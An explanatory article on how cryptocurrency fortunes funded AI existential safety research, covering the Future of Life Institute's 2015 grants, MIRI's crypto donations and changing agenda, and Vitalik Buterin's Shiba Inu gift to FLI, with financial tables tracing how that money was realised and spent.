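# How cryptocurrency wealth shaped academic research on AI existential safety

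## The research field and how crypto gifts reach it

AI existential safety is research meant to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. Since the mid-2010s, some of its funding has come from people who grew rich on cryptocurrency, which is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a ledger shared across a network of computers. The units of a cryptocurrency, or of a project built on one, are called tokens. Bitcoin, the best-known token, rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000 during 2017, and these donors can give more when such prices are high.

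### What the researchers study

Researchers in the field worry about AI systems more capable than today's. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument. As systems improve, they will take longer sequences of actions towards goals without human supervision. Those goals may conflict with human interests, for instance because gathering resources helps with almost any goal. Much of the technical work is therefore on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Other researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, test models for dangerous abilities, or study how governments might regulate them.

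*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early survey of research directions, focuses on extinction rather than catastrophes in general because extinction is relatively concrete and people readily agree that it would be bad.

A second research community, usually called AI ethics, studies harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two communities work together. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Some ethics researchers hold that safety research draws talent, attention and funding away from people whom AI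 is harming now, so the source of safety funding is part of their disagreement with the field.

The two camps are less separate than they look from the numbers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of 3,555 papers, found that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. "AI safety" is also a broader label than "AI existential safety". *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues from its own survey of the literature that people do safety research for many reasons and that the field is not mainly about mitigating existential risk. A paper on making image classifiers robust to odd inputs may count as AI safety even if its author never thought about extinction. A donor who wants to fund existential safety has to decide whether that paper qualifies.

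Estimates of who does the work depend on the same decision. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of organisations posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement (which uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good), found about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its technical list includes company teams at Anthropic (40 people) and Google DeepMind (30), independent institutes such as METR (31), a British government institute (50), and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (10). University groups make up roughly a fifth of the technical total. An academic who works on technical safety objected in the comments that many people do such research without belonging to a safety organisation, so the academic share is probably larger. The company share may also be too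 low, because Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on just one area of company research, adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training.

### The money before crypto: FLI's 2015 grants

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, did almost all of this research. Together they spent an estimated $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Academic computer scientists had few places to apply for grants on the subject.

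That changed in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk, whose fortune came from companies such as Tesla rather than cryptocurrency, then promised FLI $10 million for research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge said most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

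Nearly 300 applicants to FLI's competition asked for a total of about $105 million. FLI chose 37 teams, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Musk contributed up to $6 million to this round. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1.186 million because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

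FLI has published totals between $6.5 million and $7.1 million for the round. The individual grants in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million:

- 32 research projects shared $4.76 million, an average of just under $150,000 each.
- One policy research centre, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, received $1.5 million.
- Four conferences and training programmes shared $450,000.

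Of the 32 project leaders, 25 worked at universities. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on how machines might learn human values. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how a learning system can detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Other teams studied autonomous weapons, ways to verify software mathematically, and AI's effect on the economy. MIRI received $250,000 for its alignment research, much of it in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions.

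These grants are the baseline for the crypto gifts that followed. The money came from a wealthy donor outside crypto and was awarded through a public competition with a review panel, in modest sums across a wide range of topics. AI Impacts warned in February 2017 that these academic grants would run out in 2018 and might leave a "funding cliff". Crypto prices soared between that warning and 2018, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 as the year when people with crypto fortunes made a number of donations to MIRI.

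### From token to research budget

US tax rules favour donors who give tokens that have risen in price directly to a charity over those who sell the tokens, pay tax on the gain and give away what remains. The IRS, the American tax authority, treats tokens as property in its *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions*, so selling them produces a taxable capital gain, roughly the sale price minus what the owner paid. According to an earlier set of IRS answers, someone who gives tokens to a charity has no taxable gain. A donor who has held the tokens for more than a year can also generally deduct their full market value on the day of the gift.

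The incentive is strongest after a boom. Fidelity Charitable, which manages charitable accounts for donors, received nearly $70 million in digital currencies in 2017, up from $7 million the year before (Roberts, 2018, *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*).

The donor sends the tokens to the charity's wallet, which stores the private keys that control them. To deduct more than $5,000, the donor needs a qualified appraisal and a form on which the charity confirms that it received the tokens, but not that the appraised value is correct. The charity then sells the tokens through an exchange or a dealer to get the dollars it needs to pay, for example, a doctoral student. It must report the sale to the IRS if it sells within three years of the gift.

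A large crypto gift can lose value when it is sold. On an exchange, each buyer offers a price for a limited quantity. The highest offers can cover a small sale, but a large one uses them up, and the seller must then accept lower and lower offers. Other traders who see a big holder selling may also withdraw their offers or rush to sell first. For a token with few buyers, the quoted price is therefore a poor guide to what a huge holding will sell for.

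Suppose a donor bought 100 million units of an invented token at one cent each, and the token now trades at $1. The donor gives all of them to a research charity. The nominal value of the gift, the number of tokens multiplied by the market price that day, is $100 million. The charity sells everything at once:

| Tokens sold | Average price | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 million | $0.95 | $9.5 million |
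| Next 20 million | $0.75 | $15 million |
| Next 30 million | $0.45 | $13.5 million |
| Last 40 million | $0.15 | $6 million |
| All 100 million | $0.44 | $44 million |

The charity gets $44 million from the sale, which is the gift's realised value. A headline about a $100 million gift to research would overstate the research budget by more than half.

Donating the cryptocurrency still saves tax. If the donor had sold it in the same market for the same $44 million, the gain over the original $1 million cost would have been $43 million. A 20% tax on that gain would take $8.6 million, leaving $35.4 million to give. The donor's deduction is based on the market value on the day of the gift, not on what the charity later receives, although an appraiser may discount so large a holding.

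The charity could instead sell slowly and wait for new buyers, but it then bears the risk of price changes. Say it sells 10 million tokens on the first day for $9.5 million and keeps the other 90 million. If the price drops to 20 cents before it sells again, the rest will bring in at most $18 million, and the whole gift at most $27.5 million. If the price doubles, the charity may end up with more than the gift's nominal value. An editor's note published with the IRS's *Notice 2014-21* (2014) advised charities to sell on the next business day because prices fluctuate so much. That makes sense for a small gift of bitcoin, but for a huge gift of an obscure token it may mean selling at the worst prices in the table.

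Donors can also misjudge how much a crypto gift will raise. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expected FLI to raise at most $10–25 million from the Shiba Inu tokens he gave it in 2021. It raised about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*.

### How a donor can change a field

A donor can shape research by choosing who enters the field, even without telling professors what to write. A doctoral fellowship or a first grant may determine what a young researcher works on for a decade. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits the field's fellowships with training junior researchers well, but argues that they reproduce the field's narrow range of methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises fieldwork by sociologists who saw a related risk, that the field's heavy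 reliance on close networks, trust and reputation may lead to intellectual monoculture. If the people who pick fellows come from the same network, the donor's money may strengthen that network even when the donor takes no part in the choice.

Funders also help define what counts as relevant, because every call for proposals has to describe eligible work. FLI later did this with a formal definition for its fellowships. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom, which trends researchers take seriously and whom the public regards as an expert, and that these effects grow once funding bodies adopt the boundaries. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) describes a harsher case, in which tobacco companies moved money from research on the health effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer, giving scientists who needed grants a reason to adjust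 their questions. A crypto donor may have no motive comparable to the companies' interest in protecting their product, but applicants who read the eligibility rules face much the same pressure.

The conditions on a gift may also affect which research it funds. Musk's 2015 gift had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made one-year projects awkward to fund. FLI's grants allowed no more than 15% for university overheads, and FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to be funded. None of these terms restricted research topics, but Open Philanthropy thought that the pressure on budgets may have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, and that this may partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

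When donors give also affects when research starts and stops. A doctorate takes years, but a token can lose most of its value in months. A charity can protect its researchers from such a fall by selling tokens early and holding cash or an endowment (money it invests so that it can spend over many years), but not if it depends on a donor's next gift.

### What would count as evidence

A researcher who receives a grant and thanks the donor in a paper may have planned that paper already, so the grant and the acknowledgment do not show that the donor changed anything. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the 2015 grants a year and a half later, it had grown more concerned about proposals that nominally address AI safety but in practice continue what the researchers would have done anyway.

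Research on other sciences gives reason to expect this. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists to new topics, and found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount. According to the American Economic Association's account of the study, scientists mostly responded to calls close to their existing work. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared American and European programmes and found that funders' strategies clearly reshaped the projects they funded, but had a more moderate effect on the resulting publications.

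Good evidence would therefore show that a researcher's papers changed after the grant. It would also need a comparison, because whole fields change direction together. Many AI researchers turned to language models after 2022, whoever was paying them. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) offers a model. It compared a control group with American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and whose funding suffered as relations between the two countries worsened. The affected scientists were markedly more likely to switch topics. A study of crypto money might compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, or groups that lost a donor in a crash with similar groups that did not. Where no such comparison exists, researchers' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done and documents showing that a project began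 or ended with the money are useful but weaker evidence.

A donor can also change a field without changing anyone's research interests. If a fellowship keeps a student in alignment research who would otherwise have left for another subject, the field gains a researcher and perhaps a topic. Showing this effect requires evidence of what the student would have done without the fellowship.

Open Philanthropy tried to answer such questions for the 2015 round. It thought that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before it added its money, though some of them might have survived on smaller budgets. Four funded projects would probably have been eliminated in the first round without the support of one reviewer, Dario Amodei, who then advised Open Philanthropy and now heads Anthropic. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely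 to have done similar work anyway. Nine other projects looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. These are a funder's judgements about its own grants, made with low confidence and no control group.

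## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its crypto donors

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main work. By then it accepted Bitcoin, and in that winter's fundraising appeal MIRI (2013) also invited gifts in XRP, the token of the payment network Ripple, and noted that both tokens had recently jumped in value.

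MIRI's first large crypto gift came from Jed McCaleb, who had created Ripple and founded the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. In CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said he had asked McCaleb for advice on accepting XRP and learned that McCaleb was already thinking of giving some. At the exchange rate on the day, the gift was worth $525,000, a third of MIRI's donations that year. MIRI (2014) expected the gift and a successful fundraiser to pay for the beginnings of a full-time research team.

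The gift left MIRI with more XRP than it wanted to hold. It exchanged some for dollars and Bitcoin, offered some to its supporters and kept a large part as an investment. The price of XRP rose sharply soon after the gift. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for roughly $227,000, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). At that rate, the whole holding would have brought in about $900,000.

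### What the researchers worked on

MIRI's mathematicians worked mainly on agent foundations. One of their problems, logical uncertainty, concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check.

If no computer has yet reached a particular digit of pi, a sensible person would say it has about a 10% chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because it in effect describes a reasoner who has already finished every possible calculation. The theory requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The digit's value follows from the definition of pi, which the person accepts with certainty, so the true value must get a probability of 100% and every other value 0%.

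An AI system that checks a program before running it, or designs its own successor, would face the same difficulty. The program's behavior is a mathematical fact, but working it out may take too long. A theory of how such a system should reason therefore has to cover guesses about mathematical facts.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a solution called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. One share might pay $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise, with similar shares for other mathematical statements. Each day an algorithm sets the prices, and trading programs look for mistakes in them. The prices count as a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. ("Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.) If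 the algorithm kept pricing the "7" shares for distant digits at 30 cents, a program could sell them repeatedly and profit as the true digits came in, since only about one in ten would pay out. To prevent this, the algorithm has to bring the price close to 10 cents.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, readily admitted that logical induction is of no practical use to people who build AI systems (Soares, 2018). He described the aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. With logical induction, MIRI could write down a theory of reasonable probabilities for mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to do a few years earlier.

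In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review five of MIRI's best recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. With one notable exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress.

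By the start of 2017, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had looked closely at agent foundations and declined to fund its expansion. It gave MIRI $500,000, though it had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

### The boom of 2017

In May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether (ETH), the token of the Ethereum network. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called it the largest donation MIRI had received. The donation was more than half of what MIRI spent in 2016.

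Open Philanthropy then partly changed its mind. In October, after an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) that the grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and that it remained sceptical on balance.

MIRI's annual fundraiser ran through December, when crypto prices were near their peak. It raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, and 66% of the money came in cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and ether. Buterin made the largest gift, $763,970 in ether, near the end of the month. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in Bitcoin. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, matched other people's donations with nearly $300,000, also in Bitcoin.

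According to MIRI (2018), the institute raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and about 42% of the money was cryptocurrency. Without the crypto gifts, it would still have raised one and a half times as much as in 2016.

Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, and MIRI's crypto donations fell by $1.2 million and made up 23% of its income. Its total income dropped by only 12%, to $5.1 million, because other donors gave more. A second Ethereum investor, based in Canada, gave $1.02 million of that. MIRI (2019) thought crypto giving might recover if prices kept rebounding.

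### Software experiments and unpublished results

While this money was coming in, MIRI continued its work on agent foundations but also began several projects that relied much more on programming. The most ambitious was a search for a new basis for machine learning. Today's systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting network may work well even though nobody understands how it reaches its answers. MIRI hoped to find another general method that people could understand from the start and therefore align more easily. In other projects, it looked for parts of thinking that software could carry out transparently and tested particular alignment problems in code. MIRI did much of the programming in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers.

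Outsiders know few details of the research because MIRI decided to keep most results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. Soares said that an insight into alignment might also help someone build dangerous AI sooner, and that researchers reported thinking more freely when they did not have to consider this risk before every conversation. He also said that MIRI was in a hurry, that writing for outsiders took time away from research, and that MIRI did not expect outsiders to find the work useful yet.

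Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get scientific feedback and raise money, since donors would see less of the work. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier. The policy now seemed workable, partly because MIRI no longer considered outreach its particular strength and partly because funding was "less of a bottleneck" than before.

### Did the money change the agenda?

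The new projects predated the crypto boom. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, before the $1.01 million gift, announced new exploratory research that would stay private until at least late 2017. MIRI was also hiring software engineers by then. It said it had changed its priorities because its staff had come to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Departures also played a part, as another MIRI programme, on the safety of systems resembling current machine learning, shrank in 2017 after the researchers working on it left.

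Budgets offer a second test. On 1 December 2017, before most of that month's donations, MIRI (2017) published a plan to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly engineers. Its later forecasts and spending show what changed after the money arrived:

| Year | Plan of December 2017 | Forecast of November 2018 | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.9 million | – | $2.1 million |
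| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.5 million | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | $4.8 million | at least $5.4 million |

With the fundraiser's surplus, MIRI reached its planned 2019 budget a year early. MIRI (2018) said the unexpected donations let it run more free workshops to interest programmers in AI risk, offer better salaries to senior recruits, give raises to staff who had accepted low pay, and take on more summer interns. It also spent about $300,000 securing and fitting out a new office.

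Hiring did not speed up in the same way, and suitable people seem to have been harder to find than money. MIRI still aimed to hire ten people but added only three research staff in 2018. By the following year, it thought six to eight hires by the end of 2019 was most likely.

MIRI (2017) had calculated that $850,000 would fund its full two-year growth plan. The third of the fundraiser's donations made in ordinary money came to almost exactly that sum. This supports the view that, without crypto, MIRI would have pursued the same research with a smaller budget. The comparison is imperfect, because some of those donors may have given only because the poker players were matching them in Bitcoin, and because MIRI set its targets after receiving the May gift.

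Secrecy is the most likely exception. Before the boom, MIRI had already decided to keep its research private, but only as a temporary measure that it would review that autumn. Soares's remark about funding suggests that better finances helped MIRI make privacy the rule. Crypto donors were at most partly responsible, because Open Philanthropy's grant had also eased the funding constraint.

### Contact with universities

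Little of this money reached university researchers directly. MIRI employed its own staff, and Open Philanthropy described it as outside mainstream academia. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside assessment for donors, similarly described MIRI's mathematics as "unlikely to be produced by academics".

MIRI had some contact with academia. In 2017 its researchers presented papers at academic conferences on reasoning, formal epistemology and AI ethics. One of these, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, was about how an agent should decide when someone else can predict its choice. MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* later accepted a lightly edited version. In 2018 two people connected with MIRI ran a retreat for students and alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MIRI's interns held a joint workshop with interns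 from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A summer programme that MIRI ran with a partner organisation drew more than 170 applications for 30 places.

In 2018, MIRI's spending rose by almost 80%, but it published less research for academics to build on than it had expected. For several years MIRI rated its published progress in different research areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). For 2018, Garrabrant had predicted a 3 both in decision theory and in how agents model a world that contains them. The actual scores were 2 and 1. These scores do not measure everything MIRI learned, because more of the research stayed private than Garrabrant had foreseen.

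Soares saw another obstacle in academic AI, which had no obvious place to publish a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused. He also thought MIRI's own academic papers had explained this badly.

### A failed programme and the largest gifts

By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the research they had started in 2017. Soares wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI was spending more than $7.4 million a year and had no settled plan.

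MIRI then received the two largest crypto gifts in its history. The investor who had given ether in May 2017 gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency designed to keep a stable value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. Just before MIRI announced this gift in 2021, Buterin unexpectedly gave it 1,050 ETH worth $4,378,159. He also gave the Shiba Inu tokens to FLI that year. Together, the two gifts to MIRI exceeded two and a half years of its spending at the 2020 rate.

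MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* gives the schedule for spending the MKR gift. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the money in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI described this as a time restriction and mentioned no restriction on topic. Because MIRI had sold the tokens, a later fall in their price could not reduce the yearly sums.

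MIRI soon used its freedom to choose topics. During 2021 and 2022 it looked for better plans, continued agent foundations research on a small scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. A funder who paid only for defined projects would have had little to support. The MKR allowance could cover between a third and almost half of MIRI's annual spending in these years, and MIRI did not need to run a fundraiser. A grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 also helped.

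In 2023 MIRI made its largest change of direction since 2013. It began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI (2024) gave only non-financial reasons for the change. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and they had found politicians and the public more receptive to warnings about extinction than they had anticipated, especially after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

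Some staff disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, thought research was still its greater strength over the medium and long term, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation. She later helped start a team for that purpose. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, said the team would study the technical side of rules and standards for AI.

### What the last MKR money paid for

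When the final $5.6 million of the MKR gift became available in 2025, MIRI's work was very different from the research it was known for when the donor first gave. It spent about $7.1 million that year. Its main project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues for stopping the race to build superhuman AI. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than MIRI earned from it. About seven people worked on communications, while a separate governance team drafted an international treaty and advised officials. MIRI continued only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

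MIRI has not matched particular expenses to particular gifts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the MKR money paid for the book. The fall in its reserves does show how much it relied on past donations. MIRI (2024) expected to end 2024 with $16 million, mostly in ordinary stocks and bonds, and a year later it expected to have $10 million left. That $6 million difference is close to the size of the last part of the MKR gift. So money from a crypto investor who had supported MIRI since its years of mathematical research probably helped pay for a public campaign and a draft treaty.

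In December 2025, with its reserves shrinking, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped for $6 million and raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF, through which Jaan Tallinn makes many grants, matched the first $1.6 million. Counting the matching money, this was MIRI's largest fundraiser, but donors gave less than the roughly $2.2 million they had given in December 2017.

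In a footnote to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI noted that crypto markets had been down for much of the last quarter of 2025. It thought this might have reduced giving by donors with crypto wealth, who had often been generous in boom years. The pattern of 2017 and 2018 makes this plausible. But MIRI didn't report what share of the 2025 donations came from crypto, and it had also changed its work since it last asked these donors for money. A year earlier, it had warned that people who had funded alignment research might not want to pay for communications and policy.

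In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the fundraiser's shortfall. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million, almost three times what the fundraiser had brought in. These donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and most of the money came from outside crypto.

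## Buterin's Shiba Inu gift to the Future of Life Institute

Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI, made in Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens, raised more than a hundred times as much as the ether he gave MIRI that year. In 2020 FLI had spent $469,000 and paid no salaries, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. By the end of 2021 FLI had $537.1 million.

### How the tokens reached FLI

The creators of SHIB hoped it would become the next Dogecoin, a token that began as an internet joke and later soared in price. In 2021 they sent half of the supply to Buterin without asking him. The owner of an ordinary crypto wallet cannot refuse incoming tokens, so the creators could advertise that Ethereum's co-founder held half of all SHIB. According to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a chronology on the effective altruism movement's forum, they assumed he would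 never sell, and the SHIB and similar tokens he had received were worth about $13 billion at their peak.

Buterin expected the bubble to burst and wanted to sell first. By his account, retold in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026), he had to add two 78-digit numbers to get access to the tokens. One was on paper in his backpack. The other was in a closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and asked her to read it out.

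Buterin sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He then split his remaining SHIB between two recipients. Half went to a Covid relief fund for India, now called CryptoRelief. Fortune (2021) reported that this grass-roots group had handed out $1.4 million worth of supplies in the three weeks before the gift. It now had to work out how to sell a huge holding of a token created as a joke. CryptoRelief later spent part of the money on medical infrastructure in India and part on Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative.

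FLI got the other half. The forum chronology credits effective altruists with encouraging Buterin to sell the tokens and give to good causes, but he has said he chose FLI because of the plan it showed him. Based on that plan, he thought he was funding AI research as one part of work on all the major existential risks, including biological and nuclear ones. The plan also included work for peace and on what Buterin calls "epistemics", which means helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them.

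### What FLI got for the tokens

FLI's accounts show that within two years it received the gift, the gift lost value, and the money left the institute. The 2020 and 2021 figures are from its tax returns, and the 2022 figures are from its *Statements of Financial Position*.

| Millions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.5 | 670.5 | 0.02 |
| Interest and dividends | under 0.01 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
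| Losses on assets | 0 | 123.6 | 150.8 |
| Spending, including grants | 0.5 | 16.1 | 379.0 |
| Net assets at year's end | 2.4 | 537.1 | 11.6 |

Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. (The 2021 entries add up to $1.2 million less than the year-end figure, probably because some of the assets FLI still held had risen in price.)

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records gifts at their fair value when it receives them, according to its 2025 *Financial Statements*. If it did the same in 2021, the $670.5 million is close to the nominal value of the SHIB, since FLI's other donors had given less than half a million dollars the year before. The $123.6 million loss is the difference between the recorded value of the assets FLI sold in 2021 and their sale price.

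Subtracting the loss from the contributions gives a realised value of about $547 million, or 82 cents for each dollar FLI recorded. This estimate is rough because the loss may include sales of other investments, and FLI may still have held some SHIB in December. FLI had sold nearly all its tokens by the end of 2022, when its digital assets were worth $28,400.

Buterin knows the token market as well as anyone, but he had expected $10–25 million, less than 4% of the recorded value.

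The public learned the size of the gift almost three years later. Bordelon (2024) reported in the Politico article *AI apocalypse* that FLI, a little-known group with around two dozen employees, had received $660 million from a single crypto donor. That figure is close to the gift's nominal value, but FLI never had that much to spend.

News reports also disagree about what Buterin's own figure of $500 million covers. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) gives nearly $500 million as the total for FLI and CryptoRelief. Malwa gives that figure for FLI alone and adds that CryptoRelief sold its half for a similar amount. FLI's tax return shows that Malwa is right, because FLI could not have ended 2021 with $537.1 million if it had received only part of $500 million.

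Selling the SHIB protected FLI from a collapse in that token but not from other losses. In 2022 its investments lost $150.8 million, more than a quarter of what it owned at the start of the year. Of this, $90 million was lost on assets it sold, and most of the rest came from falling prices of assets it still held. FLI published a single figure for all its investments, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss came from tokens rather than shares or other securities. Including the loss on sales in 2021, FLI lost $274.4 million, which was about 41% of the recorded value of the 2021 contributions and about 40 times the size of its whole 2015 grant round.

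### Where the 2022 grants went

FLI reported $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022. The number looks like an enormous research programme, but at least half of the money went to two new foundations run by members of FLI's own board:

- The Lightcone Foundation received $162,587,667.
- The Future of Life Foundation received $25,025,000.

Both grants are listed in Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile compiled from tax returns. Kindora dates them to 2025, but they appear in the recipients' returns for 2022. According to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, the Future of Life Foundation reported contributions of $25,025,000 that year. According to Siviq, which publishes data from tax filings, the Lightcone Foundation reported receiving the same $162,587,667 from related organisations.

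The Lightcone Foundation was founded in Nevada in 2022 to support the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants, and had no employees that year. Its four directors, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board. About $112.6 million of what it received was in publicly traded securities. It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the internet forum LessWrong.

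Lightcone's only grant in 2022 was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to set up a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to other charities. Lightcone ended the year with $147.7 million. FLI's own net assets fell by 98% that year, but its leaders still controlled a large part of Buterin's gift through Lightcone.

The other $185.1 million is much harder to trace. Kindora lists smaller grants to outside groups, such as two payments totalling about $5 million to the Improve the News Foundation, but its dates are unreliable. Even if FLI had made every grant of uncertain date in 2022, more than $150 million would have no named recipient. The most likely explanation is that Kindora's list is incomplete, so the missing recipients are not evidence that FLI hid anything. However, these figures are not enough to calculate what share of the gift reached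 researchers.

Some of the money later came back to FLI. In 2023 FLI raised $4.9 million, spent $16.3 million and ended the year with $1.2 million. In 2024 its contributions rose to $21.1 million, although individual and new donors gave only $85,000. FLI says on its *Finances* web page that it covered the difference from its endowment, and that Buterin's donation partly serves as that endowment.

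According to the 2025 audit, one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. The only grant FLI reported from a related organisation, $45,197,838 from the Lightcone Foundation, accounts for almost all of that revenue, so Lightcone is the donor. FLI set up Lightcone with its own money, and FLI's executive director, Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board.

FLI regards the endowment as a guarantee of its independence. No outside funder can end its work by withdrawing a grant, and a fall in the price of SHIB or ether no longer affects it directly. But this independence also removes a check on FLI, because it does not need to persuade a new donor, or Buterin, that a change of direction is wise.

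Kindora's undated profile *Lightcone Foundation* appears to put the foundation's assets at $174.4 million. Payments at the 2025 level would use that up in about four years, unless investment returns or new gifts replaced some of it.

### Research and advocacy

FLI used part of Buterin's gift for a $25 million grant programme that included research fellowships in his name. It also hired staff for politics and public communication. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and by 2024 it had teams working on policy in Washington and Europe.

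FLI's policy work began earlier than this. Its tax return for 2021 lists pay for only two people, Aguirre and a director of US and international policy, Jared Brown. In 2022 the highest-paid staff included two policy directors and a director of communications. FLI was therefore hiring for advocacy as soon as it had the money, before ChatGPT made AI a popular political subject. The later change was mostly in scale and emphasis.

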